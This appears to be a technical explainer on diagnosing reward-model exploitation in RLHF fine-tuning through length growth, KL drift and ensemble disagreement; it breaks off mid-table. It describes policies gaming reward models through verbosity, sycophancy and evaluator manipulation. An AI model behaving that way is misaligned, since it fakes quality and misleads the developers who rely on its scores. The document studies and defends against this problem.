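# Diagnosing the cause of reward-model exploitation in RL fine-tuning from length growth, KL drift and ensemble disagreement

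## Reward models, and the causes of exploitation that have to be told apart

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second neural network (the reward model) learns from those comparisons to score any answer, and the language model then trains to produce answers that score highly. Developers use RLHF because most people can say which of two answers they prefer, but nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question. Its weak point is that the score is an estimate based on a limited number of comparisons, and training hard to raise it tends to find answers for which the estimate is wrong.

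When that happens, the score keeps climbing while the answers stop improving or get worse. The answers also grow longer, the model drifts away from where it started, and scoring models that used to agree begin to differ. The developers then have to work out which fault is responsible, because a bias in the human judgements and a bug in the training code can produce much the same curves but need entirely different repairs.

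Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a small example. They asked a language model a riddle (what is full of holes but still holds water?) and let a small scoring model pick the best of a growing number of candidate answers. Out of ten candidates it picked "A sponge", with a score of 0.23. Out of a hundred it picked a sentence about a tornado, with a score of 0.90. A scoring model five hundred times larger, which stood in for the quality that the experimenters wanted, gave the sponge 0.48 and the tornado −0.34. So a wider search had bought a higher score and a worse answer. Out of thirty thousand candidates the winner was a pothole, which the large model put at 0.55, above the sponge. That should worry anyone inclined to treat a big scoring model as the truth. (Single questions are erratic, as Gao and colleagues warn; the clean trends appear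 only in averages over many.)

### From comparisons to a score

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers start with a language model that has already had supervised training on good example answers. They give it a prompt $x$, sample two responses, and ask a labeller which is better. For each comparison, they record the prompt, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$.

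To turn such records into a score, one needs an assumption about how preferences arise. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

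When two responses have equal rewards, the labeller is equally likely to choose either. The labeller chooses the response with the higher reward 73% of the time if the rewards differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3.

The reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Typically it is a copy of the supervised model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Its training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss,

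$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

which is small when the preferred response gets a clearly higher score and large when the order is wrong.

This loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt changes neither the loss nor, as Rafailov and colleagues show, the policy that is optimal under the training objective below. A raw score of 4 therefore means nothing on its own, and the raw scores of two reward models are not comparable until they are aligned. Gao and colleagues aligned them by shifting each reward model's scores so that the untrained policy's average was zero.

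The loss also doesn't depend on why labellers preferred an answer. A reward model can lower it by using any trait that helps predict the winner, whether that is accuracy, a confident tone, bullet points or length. If longer answers won more often in the data, the model can lower its loss by scoring length, even if labellers cared only about the extra information those answers happened to contain.

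### What training maximises

With the reward model in hand, developers train the language model by reinforcement learning. The model under training is the policy, $\pi$; a frozen copy of it from the start of the run is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The standard objective is expected reward minus $\beta$ times the policy-reference KL:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\, r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

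The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence term is the average of $\log \pi - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ over responses sampled from the policy, where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy assign to a response. It is zero when the two policies are identical and is measured in nats. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises divergence from the reference policy. Developers use this penalty because the reward model learned from responses that resembled the reference policy's, and they have little reason to trust its scores on other responses. The penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer. In practice, the code subtracts $\beta(\log \pi - \log \pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each response's score and maximises the result.

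This objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, define a new distribution by reweighting the reference policy,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Solve this for $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, put the result into the objective, and the reward terms cancel. What remains is $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \| \pi^*)$. The policy has no influence on the first part, and the second part is at its largest, zero, exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$.

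Suppose the reference policy gives two responses the same probability, and the reward model scores one of them 0.2 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring response $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.05$, the factor is $e^{4}$, or about 55. The factor is the same whether the extra 0.2 reflects a better answer or a reward model that scores an extra paragraph too highly. Even a policy that solves the objective perfectly therefore exploits every reward-model error on responses to which the reference policy gives nonzero probability.

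Actual runs stop before reaching this optimum, and some have no penalty. Gao and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero in most of their reinforcement-learning experiments.

Several methods can obtain higher-reward responses from a policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses from the current policy and raises the probability of those that did better than expected. The clipped objective in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) removes the incentive to move any probability far in one update. PPO normally needs a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic and instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their scores as the baseline. An error that shifts every score in the group by the same amount therefore has no effect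 on a GRPO update, while one that favours some responses over others does. Best-of-n sampling does not train the policy. It draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

### Proxy, gold and true reward

The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, and the true reward is the quality that the developers want. Nobody can measure the true reward directly. Human evaluation estimates it but is slow and expensive, so experiments that need thousands of measurements often use a gold reward model instead, a larger reward model whose scores are treated as the truth. Gao and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, holding out a tenth of the pairs for testing. When they then trained a model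 or selected responses against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Reward exploitation means gaining proxy reward through the reward model's errors rather than through better answers. Overoptimization is the later stage, in which proxy reward still rises but true reward falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), reserves "reward hacking" for optimization that raises the proxy while degrading the true objective. The wider definition of exploitation given above is more useful for diagnosis because it covers the problem before true reward falls. For example, if a policy gains two points of proxy reward, one from better answers and one from errors, exploitation is already well under way even though every human evaluation shows progress.

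Overoptimization also differs from ordinary overfitting. As Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure, whereas an overoptimized policy really does improve on the measure, but the measure no longer tracks the goal. Testing the policy on fresh prompts with the same reward model therefore will not expose exploitation. A policy that has learned to pad its answers will pad them on fresh prompts too, and the reward model will score the padding just as highly.

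### Where the extra score can come from

There are five faults in the reward that can lift the score without lifting quality, and two further explanations that involve no reward error.

A *shared spurious feature* is a surface trait that every reward model trained on the data rewards more than it should. Length is the standard example. Up to a point, longer answers in the preference data were better, and the reward model extends the pattern to answers longer than any it has seen. In Wang and colleagues' account, when training compresses complicated preferences into one number, verbosity and deferential formatting make up much of the score because they are easy to detect and produce. For length, developers can collect comparisons in which the longer answer loses, or subtract the part of the score that length explains. Training a second reward model on the same comparisons does not help, since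 it will learn to reward the same trait.

The second reward model helps a good deal when the error is *member-specific*. Two networks that start from different random weights and train on the same comparisons will agree where the data determine the score and may differ elsewhere. A policy that trains against one of them can learn to exploit errors that the other doesn't share. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because an artefact of reward-model training raises their score. This is plausibly a member-specific error, though a rare token could in principle raise the score from every model trained on that data. The natural repair is to average the scores of several reward models, or take the lowest, so that one model's mistake no longer decides the reward. Training on more comparisons may also help, but extra passes over the old ones may not. In a test with small datasets, Gao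 and colleagues found that four passes gave no better gold score than one, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better.

*Noise selection* requires no trait. If scores are partly noise, the highest-scoring responses are disproportionately those whose scores the noise raised, so their true quality is lower than their scores suggest. A reward model is a fixed function that gives the same response the same score every time, so noise here means the variation in scores across responses that is unrelated to true reward. The remedy is a more accurate reward model or a more modest forecast of true reward. Training need not stop early, because true reward is still rising.

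*Heavy-tailed error* is a related but more dangerous cause. A few responses have errors so large that they dominate the average score, so a policy can raise its expected reward by producing them occasionally and leaving its other answers unchanged. Capping the reward removes this incentive. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the scores of the two open reward models they tested looked light-tailed. This makes heavy-tailed error less likely in similar models but doesn't rule it out.

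With *biased labels*, the fault lies in the preference data. The labellers favoured the unwanted trait, and the reward model learned their preferences correctly. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball, because the raters judged by what they could see. In conversation, labellers can favour agreement in the same way. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that made the model validate nearly anything users told it, and rolled it back on 28 April. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics. He notes in his textbook that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when they give supportiveness more weight than accuracy. This does not establish that labels were to blame in the GPT-4o case, but it shows how biased labels could produce such behaviour. A larger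 reward model would reproduce the bias more faithfully, so the only real repair is to collect different labels, through better instructions, other raters or people with time to check the facts.

A shared spurious feature and biased labels are easy to confuse, since in both cases every reward model trained on the data will reward the trait. Asking labellers to compare a new answer with a padded version of it distinguishes the two. If they prefer the short version but the reward model scores the padded one higher, the model has learned a spurious feature from sound labels. If they also prefer the padded version, the labels are biased and the reward model is predicting the labellers' preferences correctly.

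Two other causes can produce the same symptoms even when the reward model is not at fault. The first is a *training-loop fault*, an error in the loss, the estimator or the software that might, for instance, give long responses more weight than intended. Lambert notes that researchers treat a very large KL as a possible sign of a bug or a broken model. This kind of fault has to be fixed in the code, and relabelling data would not remove it. The second is *real improvement*. Some questions need longer answers than the reference policy gave, and a policy cannot improve without moving away from its starting point. In that case no correction is needed, and a length penalty would take away a gain that users wanted.

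Lambert calls it an open research question which error produces which failure, and lists as possible sources approximation error (the reward model cannot fit the preferences), estimation error (the reward model has overfitted its data) and optimization error in training the policy. These sources correspond only loosely to the causes above, and several can act in one run.

### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

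Much of the literature discusses these problems as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms.

- *Regressional*: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between proxy and goal. A basketball coach who drafts on height alone gets tall players, and gets less skill than their height led him to expect.
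- *Extremal*: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather and read too low beyond the speeds for which its makers designed it.
- *Causal*: someone acts on the proxy in a way that bypasses its link with the goal. A teacher who alters the marks raises the average, and no pupil has learned more.
- *Adversarial*: an agent with other goals works on the proxy. In the well-known and possibly untrue story, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to kill.

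*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

Gao and colleagues identify regressional Goodhart with noise selection, and extremal Goodhart with a reward model's failures on responses unlike its training data. They expect the extremal kind to account for most of the fall in gold reward. They treat causal Goodhart as a generalisation of the regressional kind, with similar symptoms. They set adversarial Goodhart aside because they judged the models in their experiments too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. That was a reasonable assumption about models of the GPT-3 generation, but it needs checking before it is applied to current ones. The survey by Wang and colleagues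 describes a whole class of exploitation in which policies treat the evaluator as something to manipulate.

Answer length can be exploited under both extremal and causal Goodhart. Under extremal Goodhart, length indicates quality throughout the training data but stops doing so when the policy writes answers longer than any in that data. Under causal Goodhart, informativeness makes answers both longer and better, but length itself doesn't improve them, so adding words without information leaves quality unchanged. Both are shared spurious features in the sense used above, but they call for somewhat different data. The extremal case needs comparisons among very long answers, while the causal case needs comparisons, at any length, in which the longer answer isn't more informative.

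The four kinds therefore do not map one to one onto the causes. Manheim and Garrabrant classify failures by how the relationship between measure and goal breaks down, but a developer needs to know where the error entered in order to fix it there. An error specific to one ensemble member may act as regressional noise on familiar responses and as an extremal failure on unfamiliar ones. The gold-model experiments contain no biased labels, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their set-up.

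### How much of a gain noise can explain

Noise selection is the one cause for which a short formula says what to expect. Take the responses that the reference policy would write. Let $X$ be the true reward of a response and $Z$ the error in its score, so that the proxy reward is $X + Z$. Suppose that $X$ and $Z$ are independent and that both follow normal distributions. Among responses with proxy reward $\hat{x}$, the average true reward is then

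$$\mathbb{E}(X \mid X+Z=\hat{x}) = \mathbb{E}(X) + \big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}(X) - \mathbb{E}(Z)\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction is the slope of a regression line, which for jointly normal quantities is the covariance of $X$ with the proxy divided by the variance of the proxy. Independence makes the covariance equal to $\mathrm{Var}(X)$ and the variance equal to the sum in the denominator. Gao and colleagues prove the formula and show that it also holds approximately when the errors are not normal but stay within a narrow band.

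So the share of a proxy gain that is real is $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$. If true reward and noise have equal variances, the share is one half, so responses that score 2 points above average on the proxy are on average 1 point better in true reward. The share is 80% if the noise has half the standard deviation of the true reward, and 20% if it has twice the standard deviation. The share also equals the square of the correlation between proxy and true reward, so it can be estimated quickly from a sample of responses with trusted human scores. At a correlation of 0.7, about half of any gain is illusory.

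The share is positive as long as true reward varies. Under these assumptions, true reward always rises with proxy reward, though by a smaller amount, so noise selection cannot be the sole cause of an observed fall in true reward. Gao and colleagues concluded from the fall in their own gold-score curves that either the noise broke the assumptions or some other kind of Goodhart effect was present.

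*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows what happens when some of these assumptions are dropped. It keeps the error independent of the goal but changes the error's distribution. If the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed, the average goal rises under selection and then levels off, even as the proxy keeps climbing. A plateau in true reward is therefore compatible with independent noise. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers, and stronger selection does harm.

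If the error is independent of true reward, then among responses with the same error, those with higher true reward have higher proxy reward, and favouring high proxy reward cannot favour low true reward. Independence alone therefore ensures that average true reward cannot fall below the reference policy's when a policy only reweights the reference policy's responses towards higher proxy reward, as the closed-form optimum does. If a run does end with lower true reward than it started with, and the measurement is sound, either the error depends on true reward or training has done something other than reweight by score. Kwa and colleagues conjecture that such dependence explains the fall that Gao's group observed, since policies that favour high-error responses may switch on features that are bad in themselves. They say more research is needed on why high-error responses have low quality.

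*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, because Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. The correction works for predicting a response's true reward but helps less in training. If the noise has the same variance for every response, the correction shrinks all score differences by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. Best-of-n still picks the same response, and in the KL-penalised objective the correction is equivalent to a larger $\beta$. The correction changes the ranking only if the score is less reliable for some responses than for others. It then requires a reliability estimate for each response, which a single reward model trained in this way does not supply.

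A fall in true reward helps identify the cause because noise alone predicts one outcome and the rival causes allow another, and any other signal must be judged in the same way. An observation multiplies the odds between two causes by the ratio of its probabilities under each, so it leaves the odds unchanged if both made it equally likely. A rising proxy reward doesn't help, since every cause described here predicts it. Growing length helps little on its own, because it fits a reward model that over-rewards length, labellers who liked long answers, a loss that weights them wrongly, and questions that needed fuller answers all along. Disagreement among reward models trained on the same comparisons is more useful for at least one distinction, between member-specific errors and a shared spurious feature. The models should differ on the policy's new responses if their errors are member-specific,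 but keep agreeing if they share a spurious feature.

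## Length growth: how much of the reward gain comes from longer answers

Answer length is often the first symptom that developers notice, since measuring it takes no labels and no second model. In a typical run it rises together with the average proxy reward, which fits useful detail as well as padding. In the experiments of *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which used language models as graders, answers to legal and financial questions grew from roughly 1,900 and 2,400 tokens to about 4,900, whichever grader supplied the reward. The paper reaches no verdict on whether this was useful elaboration, verbosity or exploitation. (Length can also go wrong in the other direction. With one grader, a small model's answers to health questions shrank from 808 tokens to about one.)

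A longer answer can also be better in one respect and worse in another, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Its rewards come from rubrics (written lists of criteria) rather than a learned reward model, but the same problem arises. Over training, answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and met more of the criteria that require something to be present. Success on those criteria correlated strongly with length, while success on criteria that require something to be absent had almost no relationship with it. A longer answer has room for more of the required points, but it also makes more claims, any of which may be false.

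What a developer would like to know is how much the reward would have risen if length had stayed where it was.

### Comparing answers of similar length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) estimated how much of the reward gain from PPO came from longer answers, using three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack contains pairs of answers from technical forums, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both responses, one of them after being told, for instance, to be unhelpful, so nobody had to judge the pair. The models had 7 billion parameters and the results are dated, but the method is still useful.

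The quantity they computed is the non-length reward gain:

1. Sample answers to the same prompts from the reference policy and the trained policy, and score them all with the reward model.
2. Sort the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide.
3. Within each bucket, subtract the reference policy's average reward from the trained policy's.
4. Average these differences, weighting each bucket by the number of answers it holds from the two policies combined.

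Dividing the result by the total reward gain gives the share of the gain that remains when we compare answers of similar length. Here is an invented example with 100 answers from each policy and two length buckets.

| Length in tokens | Answers before | Answers after | Mean reward before | Mean reward after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–119 | 80 | 20 | 0.0 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| 200–219 | 20 | 80 | 1.0 | 1.3 | +0.3 |
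| All | 100 | 100 | 0.20 | 1.06 | +0.86 |

Each bucket holds 100 answers in total, so the non-length gain is the simple average of 0.1 and 0.3, which is 0.2, or 23% of the total gain of 0.86. The other 0.66 comes from the policy now writing most of its answers at the length that already scored higher.

The two parts add up exactly whenever the samples are of equal size and every bucket contains answers from both policies. Let $p_b$ and $q_b$ be the shares of answers in bucket $b$ before and after training, and let $r_b$ and $r'_b$ be the average rewards there. Then

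$$\Delta R = \sum_b \frac{p_b+q_b}{2}\,(r'_b - r_b) \;+\; \sum_b (q_b-p_b)\,\frac{r_b+r'_b}{2}$$

The first sum is the non-length gain. The second is the gain from moving between buckets, which in the example is $-0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.6 \times 1.15 = 0.66$.

Singhal and colleagues obtained these values for ordinary PPO. The last column gives the share when they raised the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12.

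| Data | Mean length in tokens | Total gain | Non-length gain | Share | Share with stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% | 15% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% | 57% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% | 19% |

On WebGPT, the trained policy's answers scored barely higher than reference answers of the same length. The share was higher on Stack, but the reference policy's answers there were already close to the generation limit of about 256 tokens, so PPO had little room to gain reward by writing more. Singhal and colleagues also suggest that technical questions may depend more on features other than length.

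These shares are of the proxy reward and don't directly measure true reward. If the extra sentences on WebGPT contained information that readers wanted, the improvement was real but still counts as a gain from length. A high non-length share doesn't rule out exploitation either. A policy that exploits bullet points or a confident tone will score higher than the reference policy at every length, and all of that extra reward will count as non-length gain.

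The calculation also needs answers from both policies at the same lengths. When the average goes from 100 tokens to 230, few buckets contain both, so the comparison relies on the longest answers from one policy and the shortest from the other, which may not be typical of either. This is why Singhal and colleagues added the runs with a stronger KL penalty. On WebGPT, the penalty kept the average at 120 tokens. The total reward gain was much smaller, at 0.20, and 15% of it was not due to length. Length still accounts for most of the gain when the overlap is better, but the exact figure of 2% is not very reliable.

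Bucket width also matters, particularly for short answers. Two answers in the bucket from 60 to 79 tokens can differ in length by almost a third. If the longer ones score higher and the trained policy writes more of them, the calculation will count the resulting gain as non-length gain. On RLCD, where the reference policy averaged 59 tokens, the true non-length share may be lower than the table shows.

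### Training on length alone

If length accounts for most of what PPO gains, then a policy that trains on length and nothing else should do about as well. Singhal and colleagues tried it. They replaced the reward model with

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

which equals 1 when the answer has the target length $L$ and falls as the answer gets shorter or longer. The targets were 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. To check quality they used AlpacaFarm, in which a panel of OpenAI models stands in for human annotators and chooses between two answers. They also tried a baseline with no training at all, which samples eight answers from the reference policy and keeps the longest. The table gives each method's win rate against the reference policy, with its average length in tokens in brackets.

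| Data | Ordinary PPO | Length-only PPO | Length-only PPO, no KL penalty | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 53% (167) | 48% (141) |
| Stack | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 58% (248) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 51% (163) | 52% (117) |

A formula that only counts tokens did about as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. On WebGPT, their win rates were 56% and 58%, respectively. A developer who uses win rate to check for exploitation therefore can't take 58% as good evidence that the reward model taught the policy something about good answers.

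The simulated annotators may favour long answers to some extent, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, but that can't be the whole explanation for the length-only policy's gains. On WebGPT, that policy averaged 118 tokens and did better than the longest-of-eight baseline, which averaged 141. On RLCD, removing the KL penalty made the answers much longer and lowered the win rate to about even. Singhal and colleagues conjecture, without testing it directly, that the penalty matters because repetitive filler is improbable under the reference policy. A policy that has to write more while staying close to the reference policy may add description and detail, which readers like. If so, the length-only reward improved the answers by encouraging description and detail, even though it measured only length.

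### Where the reward for length comes from

Changes to PPO reduced the lengthening in these experiments but did not remove it, so Singhal and colleagues turned to the reward model. They measured the within-prompt length correlation by sampling eight answers to the same prompt, computing the correlation between length and reward across the eight, and averaging over prompts. Fixing the prompt is important because some questions call for longer answers than others and raw scores for different prompts share no common zero. Pooling answers to many prompts mixes these effects with any reward for length.

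| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt length correlation | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation after length balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy after length balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

The preference data only mildly favor longer answers. On WebGPT, the longer answer won 55.7% of comparisons, the smallest imbalance of the three datasets, yet the reward model's scores followed length most closely there. So the reward model must have amplified the imbalance.

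Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five epochs and recorded, for each comparison, the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one. For most comparisons the difference stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in comparisons the model got right by a wide margin, and the shorter one in those it got wrong by a wide margin. This suggests that a small set of easy examples, which length alone can predict, has a disproportionate effect on what the reward model learns. When nothing else in the data is easy to learn, the model relies on length. Increasing the reward model from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised accuracy only slightly, so its size was probably not the main obstacle at that scale.

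The obvious remedy is length balancing, which means discarding comparisons until the longer answer wins as often as it loses at each size of length difference, in steps of 10 tokens. On WebGPT this removed the correlation between length and reward, but accuracy fell almost to chance, so the reward model had apparently learned little besides length. On Stack the correlation also disappeared, but accuracy stayed well above chance. The policy trained with that reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with the reference policy's 203, and simulated annotators preferred its answers to those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed, perhaps because the responses written under an instruction to be unhelpful differ from the others in traits that tend to accompany length, such as detail or engagement with the question. A reward model could learn those traits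 from balanced data and still score longer answers higher. Testing this would require pairs that differ in length but not in content.

The correlation also poorly predicts how long answers will get. Singhal and colleagues augmented the data with comparisons in which a response to the right prompt beats a response to a different one. On RLCD this lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.43, but the resulting policy wrote longer answers than ordinary PPO did (112 tokens against 94). A correlation measures how consistently reward rises with length among the sampled answers, but not how steeply it rises or what happens at lengths outside the sample.

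The same work provides a useful control, a reward model trained on judgements of harmlessness. Its scores had a within-prompt correlation with length of about −0.3, and PPO against it did not lengthen the answers. PPO as Singhal and colleagues ran it therefore had no general tendency towards longer answers, and the pressure came from the helpfulness rewards. This control applies only to their training code, since *What Broke & Why* (2026) traces one case of steady lengthening to the way the loss was averaged over tokens. Direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, also lengthened answers on all three datasets, so the data also contributed. More recently, GRPO training with the reward from *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) raised benchmark results with no matching growth in length. That reward depends on how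 well a model can reconstruct the instruction from the response.

### Newer reward models and a run that kept its length

Reward models have changed a good deal since 2023, partly because developers now curate preference data with length in mind. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used Skywork data in which the preferred responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, counting the prompt). An ordinary reward model trained on these data still gave scores that correlated with length at 0.53 on RM-Bench, a test set for reward models. Adding a loss term that discourages the network from encoding which answer is longer reduced the correlation modestly, to 0.47. Both figures pool answers to different prompts, so they are not comparable with the 0.72 for WebGPT.

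Within-prompt correlations between length and reward are much lower for recent reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 512 instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark, with 64 answers to each, and found an average absolute correlation of 0.10. On mathematical questions, several of the newer reward models scored verbose answers too low.

Policies trained with such reward models can still learn to give much longer answers. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used one of the five, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO on prompts from real users. After 400 steps, the policy's answers on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, had grown from 1,171 tokens to 2,343.

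A weak correlation can still matter when the KL penalty is weak. The KL coefficient in this run was 0.001, and the reward lay between 0 and 1. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference policy, and one has a reward 0.005 higher. Under the closed-form solution for the KL-penalised objective, that answer would become $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely as the other. This is an illustration and not a prediction, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group and 400 steps do not reach the optimum. The policy may also have moved to kinds of answer that the correlation test did not cover, or the loss may have contributed to the length growth.

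The same work contains a run that did not grow. Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3) multiplies each reward by a factor that falls with length:

$$\hat{R} = R \cdot \frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the answer's length and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length in its group, the answers sampled for the same prompt. Comparing lengths within a group allows longer answers to hard questions than to easy ones. Because the penalty multiplies the reward, the policy also gains little from shortening a bad answer, whose reward is near zero anyway. A subtracted penalty lacks this property. They chose $\alpha$ by looking for the largest value at which an answer with the top reward and average length would almost always keep a reward no lower than its group's mean.

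| Model and training | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

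Qwen3-8B scored higher on Arena-Hard with GR3 than with GRPO, while writing only 7 tokens more than before training. So almost none of the 1,172 tokens that GRPO added were needed for a score that high. For Qwen3-4B the two methods tied on Arena-Hard, but GR3 added 238 tokens and GRPO added 1,235. About four fifths of GRPO's growth was therefore unnecessary, and some of the remaining fifth may have been useful. Singhal and colleagues had found weaker evidence of this in 2023. When they normalised the rewards with a running mean and standard deviation, WebGPT answers averaged 128 tokens instead of 230, and simulated annotators were almost evenly split between these answers and those from ordinary PPO.

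When Qwen3-4B was trained with GRPO, its Arena-Hard score rose by 19 points while its AlpacaEval score fell by 6. A developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have thought a doubtful run was very successful. Only the AlpacaEval score is statistically corrected for length, but the benchmarks also use different prompts, so length may not explain the whole divergence.

In the chat experiments $\alpha$ was only 0.00133, so an answer twice as long as its group's average lost about 0.13% of its reward compared with an answer of average length. This small penalty was enough to shorten answers, which suggests that the extra tokens were adding very little reward by then. GRPO divides reward differences by their spread within the group, so a small penalty can decide between nearly tied answers. This would fit the GR3 run, in which answers first grew and then became shorter once the reward had levelled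 off.

None of this shows which fault made the GRPO answers long, because a length penalty keeps answers short whether the cause is the reward model, biased labels or the loss.

Comparing runs with and without length control is also much less informative when the score falls along with the length. *How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write step-by-step instructions. Qwen3-8B scored 67.0 with 149-token answers when trained without a reward for staying near the length of the reference instructions, and 48.6 with 97-token answers when trained with it. The paper treats the longer answers as verbosity hacking. That may be right, but the same kind of grading produced both the training reward and the final score, so the 18-point difference could equally come partly from steps that a reader would have needed. Having people follow the instructions, or scoring them with a separate grader that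 corrects for length, could settle the question.

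## Content-matched pairs: testing whether the reward model pays for length itself

Neither a length penalty nor the non-length reward gain can show whether the reward model gives a higher score for length itself. To find that out, a developer has to change the length of a response and leave everything else alone. Take a response, make a longer version that adds no information, score both under the same prompt, and average the difference over many responses:

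$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[r_\phi\big(x_i, y_i^{\text{long}}\big) - r_\phi\big(x_i, y_i^{\text{short}}\big)\Big]$$

A content-matched pair is two responses with the same content that differ in one trait. Testing a reward model on these pairs requires no preference labels or training run, so a developer can do it before starting reinforcement learning.

A smaller $\hat\tau$ is enough to matter when the KL coefficient $\beta$ is lower, because a weaker penalty lets the policy gain more from the same difference in score.

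### Why a correlation cannot answer the question

Suppose two reward models score the same four answers to one question. Model A adds 0.5 for each useful fact, regardless of length, and Model B adds 0.01 for each token, regardless of content. We then pad each answer with 50 tokens that contain no facts.

| Useful facts | Tokens | Score from A | Score from B | A after padding | B after padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
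| 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
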